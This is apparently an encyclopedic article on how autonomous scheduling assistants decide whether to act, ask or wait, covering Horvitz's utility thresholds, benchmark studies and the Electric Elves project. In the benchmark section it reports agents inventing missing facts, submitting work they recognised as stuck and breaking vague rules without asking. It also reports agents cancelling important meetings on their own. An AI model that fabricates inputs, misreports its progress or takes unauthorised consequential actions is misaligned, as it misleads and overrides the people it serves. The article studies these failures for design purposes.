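# Sharing control with an autonomous scheduling assistant: when it should act, ask or wait

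## What it means to share control of a calendar

A scheduling assistant is software that reads a person's messages and calendar and can propose, book, move, cancel or decline meetings for them. Researchers were building such assistants by about 2000. LookOut, from Microsoft Research, read email and offered to turn it into appointments, and Electric Elves, at the University of Southern California, rescheduled meetings when somebody was running late. As of 2026, large technology companies sell general-purpose agents that do this work and many other tasks.

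Software can easily move a meeting, but it has difficulty working out whether the user wants it moved. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the dilemma. The agent has no certain information about what its user intends, or even where the user is. The user has that information, but every question interrupts whatever the user is doing. The interruption cost is the time and attention that a question or alert takes, whatever its content. Asking may also gain the agent nothing, because an agent that sends a question by email often cannot tell whether anybody has read it.

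### Dana's 3 pm meeting

Dana, an invented user, is stuck at a clinic at 2:30 because her appointment is running late. At 3 she has a meeting with her director and four colleagues. Her phone is in her bag, and she may not see it. Her agent has access to her calendar, location and messages. It can delay the meeting, cancel it, ask Dana, or wait.

Each of these could be right, depending on how the afternoon goes. If the doctor lets Dana go at 2:40, she will make it, and the agent should have waited. If she is there until 4, a half-hour delay only makes five people rearrange their day twice. If the director has a plane to catch, a delay amounts to a cancellation. Dana may also have called a colleague from the waiting room and settled the matter, leaving no record the agent can read.

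Dana could clear up most of this in one reply. (Not all of it: she doesn't know when the doctor will finish either, so even a prompt answer from her may be a poor one.)

### Starting, deciding, doing and answering

Saying that an agent "controls" a calendar conflates four questions: who starts an action, who is allowed to decide on it, who carries it out, and who is responsible for it afterwards.

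Suppose the agent detects the clash and messages Dana, Dana taps "delay", and the agent notifies the other five. The agent started the change and carried it out, but Dana made the decision. If Dana instead texts "running late, deal with it" and the agent picks 3:30, Dana started the change and the agent made the decision. The director receives the same notice either way and can't tell the two cases apart. In both cases the director will take it up with Dana, because complaining to a calendar program would achieve little. An agent can start, decide on and carry out a change while the person it acts for remains answerable for it.

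*Mixed initiative* is an arrangement in which either the user or the agent may start, take over or hand back a piece of work. Jiang and Arkin (2015) noted that researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, wrote that each party "contributes what it is best suited at the most appropriate time". This is a good aim, but it leaves open who decides what each party is best suited to do and when it should do it.

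*Adjustable autonomy* is an agent's ability to change, case by case, how much it decides by itself. Decision-making control is the right to make a particular decision at a particular moment. Scerri and colleagues call it a transfer of control when the agent hands that right to a person or takes it back.

An assistant can have mixed initiative without adjustable autonomy. For example, it might suggest new times unprompted and take requests, but never book anything without Dana's approval. An assistant can also adjust its autonomy with very little back-and-forth, as when it works through her invitations overnight, accepting the routine ones and leaving the awkward ones for her.

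Plain automation does not share control. Suppose Dana writes a calendar rule that declines every invitation after 6 pm. The rule acts without her, but she fixed the division of labour when she wrote it. If the chief executive invites her to dinner, the rule declines, because it has no way to make an exception or refer the decision to her.

### Three ways to get it wrong

An agent that shares control can take an *unwanted action*, such as delaying the meeting when Dana is already in a taxi. It can *miss help* that she wanted, leaving five people in a room at 3:10 wondering where she is. Or it can ask a *needless question*, which takes more of her attention than the answer justifies. For example, it might buzz her phone in the middle of an examination to confirm something already obvious from her location.

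All three appeared in a laboratory study, *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace Setting* (2024), in which people played a computer game where they sorted office deliveries with a software agent. In the pilot, an agent with high autonomy sometimes brought a label of the wrong colour, which confused and frustrated the players. An agent with no autonomy carried on with its current job while the doorbell rang, even though a delivery is lost if nobody accepts it in time. One player complained when the agent suggested the only action available.

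The main experiment, with 50 participants, compared four fixed levels of autonomy with an agent that changed level to suit the situation. The adaptive agent's teams had the highest mean score, 220 against 197 to 211 for the others, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage, so it is weak evidence either way on whether adapting improves scores. It did show that autonomy saves the user work, since players gave an average of about 30 commands to the agent with no autonomy and about 16 to the highly autonomous one.

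It is difficult to design an agent that avoids all three errors. Suppose a hundred afternoons look identical to Dana's agent, and she would want the meeting delayed on seventy of them.

- If the agent always delays, it makes thirty unwanted changes.
- If it never does anything, it misses seventy chances to help.
- If it always asks, and she always answers, it makes neither mistake. But it interrupts her a hundred times, and on seventy of those she merely confirms what the agent would have done anyway.

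Making the agent more cautious about acting replaces some unwanted changes with questions or missed help. Making it more reluctant to ask replaces some questions with unwanted changes or missed help. If the agent's information stays the same, reducing one kind of error increases another. Better information can reduce all three. For example, a text from the clinic saying that the doctor is forty minutes behind would make the right choice clear on many of those hundred afternoons. Without better information, a designer can still make the errors less harmful, for instance by making a delay easy to reverse.

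### The 1997 debate

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences whether software should make such choices at all. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Maes ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates.

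Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which the user performs each action on something visible, sees the result at once and can reverse it. Dragging a meeting from 3:00 to 3:30 is an example. His best argument is that people who can predict what an action will do feel in control, and people who feel in control are willing to answer for the result. When software acts on its own estimate of what they want, they can't predict what it will do, so they feel less in control and are less willing to answer for the result. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

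Shneiderman also told a story about his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, used it to photograph the debate, and nearly all the pictures came out focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman put some of the blame on himself for not explaining the camera, some perhaps on Wexelblat for using it, and some on the manufacturer for a design that gave poor feedback. If Dana's agent pushes the meeting past her director's flight, the blame will be divided in much the same way.

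Maes's best argument was that people delegate for reasons no interface can remove. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. People have more and more to keep track of, much of it changes while nobody is looking, and past some point they have to hand work over. She denied that this means giving up all control. Her group had built a marketplace, Kasbah, where a student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, asking $12 at first and taking no less than $9. Dana could similarly tell her agent to move events by up to half an hour but never cancel on the director.

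Maes limited her case to tasks where a mistake does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her example of a harmless mistake was a badly chosen web page, which wastes a few seconds of one person's time. A calendar doesn't fit that limit well, because wrongly moving a six-person meeting spoils the afternoon for everyone in it, including five people who never chose to use the agent.

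Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it, and that people should take responsibility for the agents they run. Shneiderman accepted hidden adaptive machinery, like that in a car engine, as long as the driver can still predict what the pedal does. ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of the conferences, summarized Shneiderman's side as arguing that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. For calendars, the desire for control is plausible, but few people get much sense of accomplishment from moving a meeting.

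Maes seems right on one point in Dana's case, which is that direct manipulation requires the user to operate the calendar, and Dana isn't there to do it that afternoon. But Shneiderman's worry applies at 4 pm, when Dana has to explain to her director a decision she didn't make. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz started from this debate and proposed combining the two approaches instead of picking one. His automation factors in its own uncertainty, and the user can start it, stop it or correct its results by hand. The question then becomes how much to delegate, and which decisions, rather than whether to delegate at all.

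### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after what is left for the user to do.

At the lowest level, the user is an **operator**. Dana plans, and the agent helps when she asks. It may suggest a delay, but it sends nothing until she approves. As a **collaborator**, she shares the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. The agent might look for a slot when all six people are free while she writes to the director.

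As a **consultant**, she no longer steers directly. The agent runs the job and asks her about preferences, such as whether the director would rather meet later today or tomorrow. As an **approver**, she hears from the agent only when it is blocked or the step is consequential, and it gives her a finished answer, such as "Move to 3:30?" On a phone screen, it is easy to miss that only the consultant shapes the options before the agent picks one.

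As an **observer**, Dana reads in a log that the meeting has moved. She cannot change the decision, and her only control is an emergency switch that shuts the agent off.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a modest one can run unattended on a narrow job. A better model alone therefore doesn't settle how much Dana's agent should involve her. They also warn that approvers who handle requests all day stop reading them. An agent that must seek approval for consequential actions first has to recognise which actions are consequential, and a half-hour delay looks trivial unless the director has that plane to catch.

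The scale describes how an agent treats its user in general, but Dana's sensible role may change from one decision to the next. She might be an observer when the agent moves a weekly catch-up by ten minutes, and an approver when it proposes to cancel a meeting with her director. The scale can allow for this if the level is read as a maximum, which is how Feng and colleagues use it when they propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Adjustable autonomy is then whatever the agent does within that limit.

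The other difficulty is that Dana's phone is in her bag, and she can't act as an approver if she never sees the request. If the agent goes ahead anyway, she becomes an observer without anyone having chosen that role for her, and if it waits, the meeting starts without her.

### Agents on the market in December 2026

Consumers can now buy agents that face these choices. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. On 2 December it extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots act through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's popular Muse and an agent from the start-up Instinct. OpenAI says that Dots can schedule meetings, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.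 OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. How much control the user keeps depends on the action. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), a Dot uses read-only tools for unprompted background research, needs the user's approval for purchases and leaves password changes to the user. Delaying Dana's meeting fits none of these categories, so it would presumably fall under the separate checks that OpenAI applies to follow-up actions, which would have to determine whether the Dot should go ahead, ask her or leave the meeting alone.

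## Choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

At 2:30, Dana's agent can delay the meeting, ask her, or do nothing. In 1999, Horvitz proposed that an agent choose between such options by estimating how likely the user is to want the action, assigning a value to each possible outcome, and taking the option with the highest expected value. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant that ran on top of Outlook.

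### LookOut

When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want her calendar for it. If the probability was high enough, the program searched the text for a date and time. It counted from the day the message was sent, so if a colleague had written the day before to propose lunch "tomorrow", it took that to mean the current day. It then opened the calendar, filled in an appointment, and left the user to correct and save it.

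When the colleague suggested only a vague time, such as "sometime next week", LookOut displayed the whole week and let the user pick a slot. Horvitz preferred an agent that does less but gets it right. Picking a slot in the right week is less work than undoing a wrong appointment and then making the right one.

The probability came from a text classifier called a linear support vector machine, which learns how much weight to give each feature of a text to separate two groups of examples. Horvitz's group trained it on about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that didn't. After that, it kept learning from the user. If she opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut labeled the message as relevant.

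LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or acted without asking, depending on the probability. In its most sociable mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and understood answers like "sure" and "nah". If the user ignored it, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A separate timing model delayed offers until the user had probably finished reading. Users could also switch to manual mode, in which LookOut only put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have stepped in. That seems a sensible way to check an agent's judgment before relying on it.

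LookOut's automatic actions went no further than a draft on the user's own screen, so after a wrong guess she usually just had to close a window. Dana's agent can do much more damage if it guesses wrong.

Horvitz drew twelve principles from this work. Several concern the decision to act, ask or wait. The agent should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh benefits against harms, time its actions well, and ask when a question would clear up something important. Others limit the harm from wrong guesses by making manual controls easy to reach and having the agent attempt less when it knows less. The rest are that the agent should provide automation worth having, behave politely, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning.

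### The threshold for acting

Let G stand for "Dana wants the meeting delayed" and A for "the agent delays it", with ¬ meaning "not". Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number for how good it is for Dana. The values here are invented.

- **u(A,G) = 1.** The agent delays the meeting, and she wanted it delayed.
- **u(A,¬G) = 0.** The agent delays it, and she didn't.
- **u(¬A,G) = 0.4.** The agent leaves the meeting alone, though she wanted it delayed. This is better than 0 because she may still manage to call someone herself.
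- **u(¬A,¬G) = 1.** The agent leaves it alone, as she wanted.

Write p for the probability that Dana wants the delay, given the evidence the agent has. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(do nothing) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

With the numbers above, acting is worth p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. Acting gets better as p rises and doing nothing gets worse, so the two lines cross. They cross at the threshold probability, p*, where the options are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives

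p* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where the harm of an unwanted action is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), and the benefit of a wanted one is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). For Dana the harm is 1 and the benefit is 0.6, so p* = 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625. If the agent could only act or stay out of it, it should delay the meeting whenever it is more than 62.5% sure that she wants the delay.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, it rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted pop-up is worse than usual, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse.

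### Adding a question

The agent can also ask Dana. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.85 if she wants the delay and 0.8 if she doesn't. One way to interpret these numbers is that she answers truthfully and the agent does as she says, so the utility is the maximum of 1 minus a penalty for bothering her. The penalty is 0.15 if she wanted the delay anyway and 0.2 if the agent asked about something she had no interest in.

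The expected utility of asking is then 0.8 + 0.05p, which barely changes with p. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility when p is below about 0.31, asking does between about 0.31 and 0.84, and acting does above that, so the agent should choose accordingly. In the example of the hundred identical afternoons, seventy called for a delay, so p is 0.7. The expected utility is 0.7 for delaying the meeting, 0.58 for leaving it alone and 0.835 for asking, so the agent should ask.

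Now suppose the action is cancelling the director's meeting, and doing so wrongly has a utility of −5. (Horvitz put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the thresholds.) The lower threshold stays at 0.31 because it doesn't depend on the utility of acting, while the upper one rises to about 0.97.

The range for asking can also disappear. In the original example, acting and doing nothing tie at p = 0.625, where each is worth 0.625 and asking is worth about 0.83. If questions become about 0.21 worse in both cases, perhaps because Dana is in the middle of an examination, asking is never the best option and the agent returns to the single threshold of 0.625. With the −5 cancellation, asking would have to become about 0.39 worse before this happened, because a more dangerous action justifies a more annoying question.

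Decision theorists call the benefit of finding something out before choosing the *value of information*. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to decide when a language-model agent should ask a question. The agent drafts some questions, simulates the answers to each, estimates the value of its best action after each answer, and averages those values. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. For Dana at p = 0.7, a reliable answer raises the value of the best choice from 0.7 to 1. The average penalty for asking is 0.165, so asking has a net gain of 0.135.

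Some questions are therefore not worth asking, however little they disturb the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) identifies these as questions whose answers would not change what the agent believes, what it has authority to do or how good its options are. Authority is a useful addition to Horvitz's model, since Dana's "yes" gives the agent permission even when it was already sure of her answer.

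An agent can sometimes get the information without asking anyone. Horvitz, in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), mentions additional sensing as an alternative to dialogue. In Dana's case, the agent could check her location again at 2:45. It can also spend more time reasoning. *PRISM* (2026), a recent design for agents that offer help unprompted, reserves its slower reasoning for cases close to the threshold, where a small change in the probability would change the decision.

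### The premises behind the rule

The argument for following this rule has five premises.

1. The probability is calibrated. Among all the occasions on which the agent gives a probability of 70%, the user wants the action on about 70% of them.
2. The agent knows the utilities.
3. It takes one decision at a time, and each stands alone.
4. The user will answer if asked.
5. Only the user's interests count.

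If all five hold, the option with the highest expected utility serves the user best on average, so it seems to be the one the agent should choose. But the last three fail in common cases, such as moving a six-person meeting. The move takes several steps, and an early one can spoil a later one. Dana may not see a question from the agent because her phone is in her bag. The agent's choice also affects the five other people in the meeting.

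Calibration and known utilities look more like engineering problems, and LookOut shows how calibration can go wrong. Half of its training messages called for a calendar, but few inboxes have that proportion. If only one message in ten calls for a calendar, a message that the classifier scores at 0.7 has a true probability of about 0.21, unless somebody corrects for the difference. With Dana's numbers, an agent should do nothing at 0.21, but this one would take the probability to be 0.7 and ask. Learning from the user's own mail would reduce the error over time.

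An agent built on a language model often has no such classifier. It either asks or doesn't as it writes its next step. Whether it detects that information is missing is therefore a more basic question than whether its probabilities are accurate.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

The test closest to a personal assistant's work is *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026). Agents attempted 516 errands in simulated everyday apps, and each errand needed input from the user. For example, the request might fit two different notes, an email address might not exist, or a payment might not match the bill. A language model played the user and could reveal only the missing facts.

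The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the errands. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when the researchers gave it the missing facts at the start. Most of the difficulty was therefore in getting information from the user rather than operating the apps. In failed runs, some agents asked too little and others asked unhelpful questions. Sometimes an agent recognised that a fact was missing and then made one up.

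In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task included the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but they usually had to start work before they could discover a gap.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries when it was given all the information it needed, but only 39.3% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. It asked about 61% of the missing details, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% and asked about only 14% of the missing details. On the programming tasks, all four models tested solved between 67% and 85% with full information, but less than 10% when they had to decide what to ask.

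This design is harsh because an agent that resolves three gaps out of four still fails the task. The share of gaps the agent asks about is a fairer guide to how a calendar agent might do, but 61% is still low. Agents can also fail after noticing a problem. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the Claude model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

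Agents seem worst at asking about rules. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 tasks, each in seven versions. One version had complete instructions, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the intended rules in 95% of runs.

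That result isn't damning by itself, because agents can't be expected to follow a rule they were never given. It is more worrying that agents given a vague rule still broke it in 53% of runs and rarely asked what it meant. Scheduling assistants are likely to get vague rules. If Dana tells hers not to move "important" meetings, these results suggest that it will probably decide which meetings are important without asking her.

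Huang and colleagues also estimated how the success rate would have changed if somebody had fully answered the questions agents did ask. It would have risen by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only about 3 where a constraint was vague or missing.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. In the NullClaw harness, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A company that buys its language model from another company therefore still has a good deal of influence over how readily its assistant asks.

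Evidence from real use is a little more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

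Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, deducted 0.1 for each that didn't, and added a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The model got better at asking questions and finishing tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

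Those rewards are in effect crude utilities. Without the bonus, a question is worth asking whenever it has more than a one in four chance of being relevant. That threshold may suit a programmer at her desk, but it is too low for Dana at the clinic.

The OpenAI and Anthropic models in these tests all have newer successors, which may well ask better.

### Whether stated confidence can serve as the probability

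Horvitz's rule requires the probability that the user wants an action, and the easiest way to get an estimate from a language model is to ask for one. This probability is separate from whether the model can carry out the action. For example, a model can report high confidence that it is able to move the meeting to 3:30 with no basis for estimating whether Dana wants it moved.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report the two things separately: confidence in the next action, and uncertainty about what the user was asking for. The agent asked for clarification whenever the uncertainty about the request passed a set level. Matsnev tested this on simulated household and shopping tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. On the household tasks, the split improved the agents' score for asking at the right times by 73% over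 a single confidence figure, averaged across five models. (The score, F1, combines the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked with the share of its requests that were warranted.)

That shows that a separate number is useful, but not that it is accurate. The clearest results on accuracy concern an agent's confidence in its own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate the chance that each solution was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77% and was correct on 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 61% and was correct on 27%.

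This sort of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct on average. The designer records the model's estimates of success and the actual outcomes, then maps the estimates onto the observed success rates. When Kaddour and colleagues did this for the GPT model, the average gap between estimated and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

Adjusting an agent's confidence numbers can't separate good work from bad if the original numbers didn't. Given one success and one failure picked at random, the GPT model rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that says "70%" on every one of Dana's hundred afternoons is perfectly calibrated if it is right on seventy of them, but under Horvitz's rule it would ask her every time. To ask her less often, it has to give higher numbers on those seventy afternoons than on the other thirty. *Uncertainty Quantification for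 LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that how useful an agent's confidence is in practice depends on how it guides action.

High stakes make this worse. The agent should cancel the director's meeting without asking only if its confidence is above about 0.97, so its estimates need to be accurate near the top of the scale. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates clustered near 100%, but only about a fifth of the solutions it rated that highly were correct. An agent that relied on such estimates would cancel nearly every time. Even if the estimates were more accurate, they would be hard to check. In a hundred decisions, an agent that is right 95% of the time makes about five mistakes, and one that is right 97.5% of the time makes two or three. Dana doesn't have enough meetings with her director to tell them apart.

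These figures don't apply directly to scheduling, because judging code is different from judging what a person wants. Dong and colleagues studied something closer to scheduling when they tested the probabilities that models gave to hidden facts they were trying to discover by asking questions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably calibrated when guessing which animal somebody had in mind, but less so when diagnosing illnesses from real doctor-patient conversations. Scheduling is probably more like diagnosis than the guessing game, since the evidence is messy and the possible explanations are open-ended.

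Training may help here too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. The model learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Similarly, Dana's agent could tell that director meetings are tricky in general, but not whether a particular one is.

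A model's stated confidence shouldn't be used in Horvitz's formula without correction. Once corrected against the user's past answers, it might be good enough for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as accepting routine invitations, provided it also separates the invitations she wants from the ones she doesn't. It isn't good enough for cancelling on the director, so the agent should ask her first, however high the stated confidence is.

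### Where the utilities come from

LookOut let users change its default utilities. Few people could say whether an unwanted delay is worth 0 or −0.5, so LookOut also let them set the two thresholds directly. Users who do this are still choosing utilities, but implicitly. If Dana tells her agent to delay meetings by itself only when the probability that she wants the delay is above 90%, and her other utilities stay the same, she has given an unwanted delay a utility of −0.55.

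An agent with an accurate probability can still choose badly if its utilities are wrong. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that Dana wants the director's meeting cancelled, and that this probability is accurate. If it treats a wrongful cancellation as an ordinary mistake worth 0, it expects 0.9 from cancelling, so it cancels. But the true value of a wrongful cancellation is −5, so cancelling is worth only 0.4 on average, while asking would have been worth about 0.85.

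The agent may be unable to tell that it has the wrong value. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that a calibrated probability can rest on an incomplete picture of the task, so low uncertainty doesn't show that an agent understands enough to act. If nothing in Dana's calendar or messages mentions the director's flight, her agent can correctly estimate how often she wants a delay and still not know how much harm this one would do. The formula also leaves out an advantage of asking, which is that Dana's reply might tell the agent something it didn't know to ask about, such as "No, he's flying at five."

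The right penalty for asking a question is just as uncertain. Dong and colleagues set it by hand and varied it, and the best fixed rule changed with it. In one series of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking until the agent was 90% confident was the best of the simple rules when the penalty was low. When the penalty was ten times as large, 50% was the better cut-off. The value-of-information rule adjusted by itself, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. At the highest penalty in that series, though, it scored −0.96 while never asking scored 0, so it was still asking questions that weren't worth the penalty.

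*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports a worse result for an adaptation of the rule. It asked about as many questions as an agent with a fixed budget for interruptions, but chose less valuable ones, and its reward was 4.5 points lower. The adaptation judged a question by how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty rather than by how much it would improve the agent's action. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that shortcut than against Horvitz's reasoning. Under his reasoning, a question about the director's plane would be worth more than one about which room to book, even if both removed the same amount of doubt.

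Dong and colleagues themselves chose the penalty for asking a question. *LHAW* (2026), another benchmark built on missing information, measures how much each question improves performance but assigns no penalty for taking the user's time. A designer using the rule in a real calendar therefore has to guess the penalty, and in Dana's example an error of 0.21 is enough to change whether the agent ever asks her anything.

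## What the agent should do when the user does not answer

At 2:30, Dana's agent calculates that asking her has the highest expected utility, so it sends the question. By 2:40 she hasn't replied, and five people are getting ready to walk to a meeting room. Her phone may be in her bag, or she may have read the message and be busy with the doctor. Horvitz's rule doesn't help here, because its estimate of the value of asking depends on the user answering.

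The Electric Elves research group ran into this problem in 2000, when it gave its own members scheduling agents. The project is unusually instructive because the group published its agents' worst mistakes.

### Friday

Ten people in the group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Each had an agent called Friday, which ran day and night. *Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes how Friday tracked its user through the calendar, a GPS receiver outdoors, infrared signals inside the building, and activity on the user's computer. When the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them. It passed any answer to the other Fridays, which notified their own users.

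Friday also volunteered people for presentations and ordered lunch by fax. It ordered lunch so often that the owner of a local Subway wondered about marketing to computers.

### Two decision trees and a time limit

The first version of Friday learned what to do from examples, using a method from an earlier scheduling program, the Calendar Apprentice. The method builds a decision tree, a series of tests on recorded facts that ends in a choice. A tree might test whether the user is in the building, then whether the meeting has more than three attendees, and end at "delay by 15 minutes".

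Each Friday agent learned two decision trees, one to choose an action and the other to choose whether to ask the user before taking it. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the training. Friday suggested an action in a dialog box, and the user picked the right one and ticked a box to show whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. Each tree used about a dozen facts, including the size of the meeting and the user's seniority and current location.

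Five people tried this for two weeks, and the published results cover two of them. One user's Friday stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and that user let it act entirely by itself. The other user chose differently from one meeting to the next, so Friday kept guessing wrong, and that user gave it no autonomy. The sample is very small, with only 20 and 10 recorded decisions, but both users seem to have trusted the agent about as much as it deserved.

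When the second tree's output was to ask the user and the user didn't answer, Friday waited indefinitely. The other attendees went to the meeting room and sat there, because their own agents had received no update. The developers therefore had Friday take the action selected by the first tree if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

This reduced the waiting, but in hindsight it has an obvious flaw. The second tree had learned to ask in exactly those situations where the user didn't trust the first tree's choice, and five minutes without a reply gives no reason to trust that choice any more.

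Scerri and colleagues, whose main paper on the project first appeared in 2002, list four failures from this period:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had generalized too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting, because the time limit ran out and it had to pick something.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
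- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had asked him first, but the time limit ran out.

A longer time limit would have helped with at most two of these, the group meeting and the presentation, which went wrong because Friday had to act on a poor guess when time ran out. With the director's meeting, the problem was that the tree could not represent that a wrongful cancellation is much worse than a wrongful delay. With the 50 delays, Friday applied its learned rule correctly each time. Each five-minute delay was reasonable on its own, but the tree selected each one separately and did not account for the growing nuisance to everyone else. One long delay at the start would have been far better than four hours of short ones.

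Scerri and colleagues thought that the trees might eventually have learned to avoid these mistakes, but only from a very large number of examples. Those examples seem hard to get, since users wouldn't want the agent to cancel dozens of meetings with the director while it learned.

### Strategies instead of single decisions

Their solution was to have the agent plan, before it asks, what it will do if it gets no answer. This plan, called a *transfer-of-control strategy*, is a sequence of two kinds of step. In one, the agent gives control of the decision to somebody, possibly itself. In the other, called a *coordination change*, it takes an action that allows more time for the decision but has a known downside, such as delaying the meeting. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

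The notation uses a letter for each step. H gives control to the human user, A gives it to the agent, and D is a delay or other coordination change. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes. H(5)A means the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes, then decides. HDA means the agent asks the user, delays the meeting if there is no answer, then decides if there is still none. The original Friday followed H whenever it asked, and the version with the time limit followed H(5)A.

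To compare strategies, the agent needs to know four things.

**Decision quality** is how good a decision each party is likely to make, taking into account the harm a wrong decision would cause. The user's is usually higher than the agent's, sometimes much higher.

**Response probability** is how likely the party in control is to decide by a given time. In Electric Elves, it depended mostly on where people were. They took about five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation and about an hour to answer a message on a Palm handheld.

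The **harm from waiting** is what the people affected lose until the decision is made. It is small an hour before a meeting and rises quickly once people are in the room.

The **coordination change** moves everyone further from the deadline, so the harm from waiting builds up more slowly, but the new time is inconvenient.

The expected utility of a strategy is then

EU = ∫ P(t) × [q(t) − W(t)] dt

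where P(t) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time t, q(t) is the quality of a decision made then by whoever is in control, and W(t) is the total wait cost up to that time. In words, the agent takes each moment at which the decision might arrive, works out what the decision would be worth after subtracting the cost of waiting for it, and averages over all those moments according to how likely they are.

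For H(T)A, where the agent takes over at time T, the formula has one part for each party:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [q(H,t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [q(A,T) − W(T)]

A delay changes the wait cost. If the agent postpones the meeting by d minutes at time s, for a price c, then the total cost at a later time t is

W(s) + [W(t − d) − W(s − d)] + c

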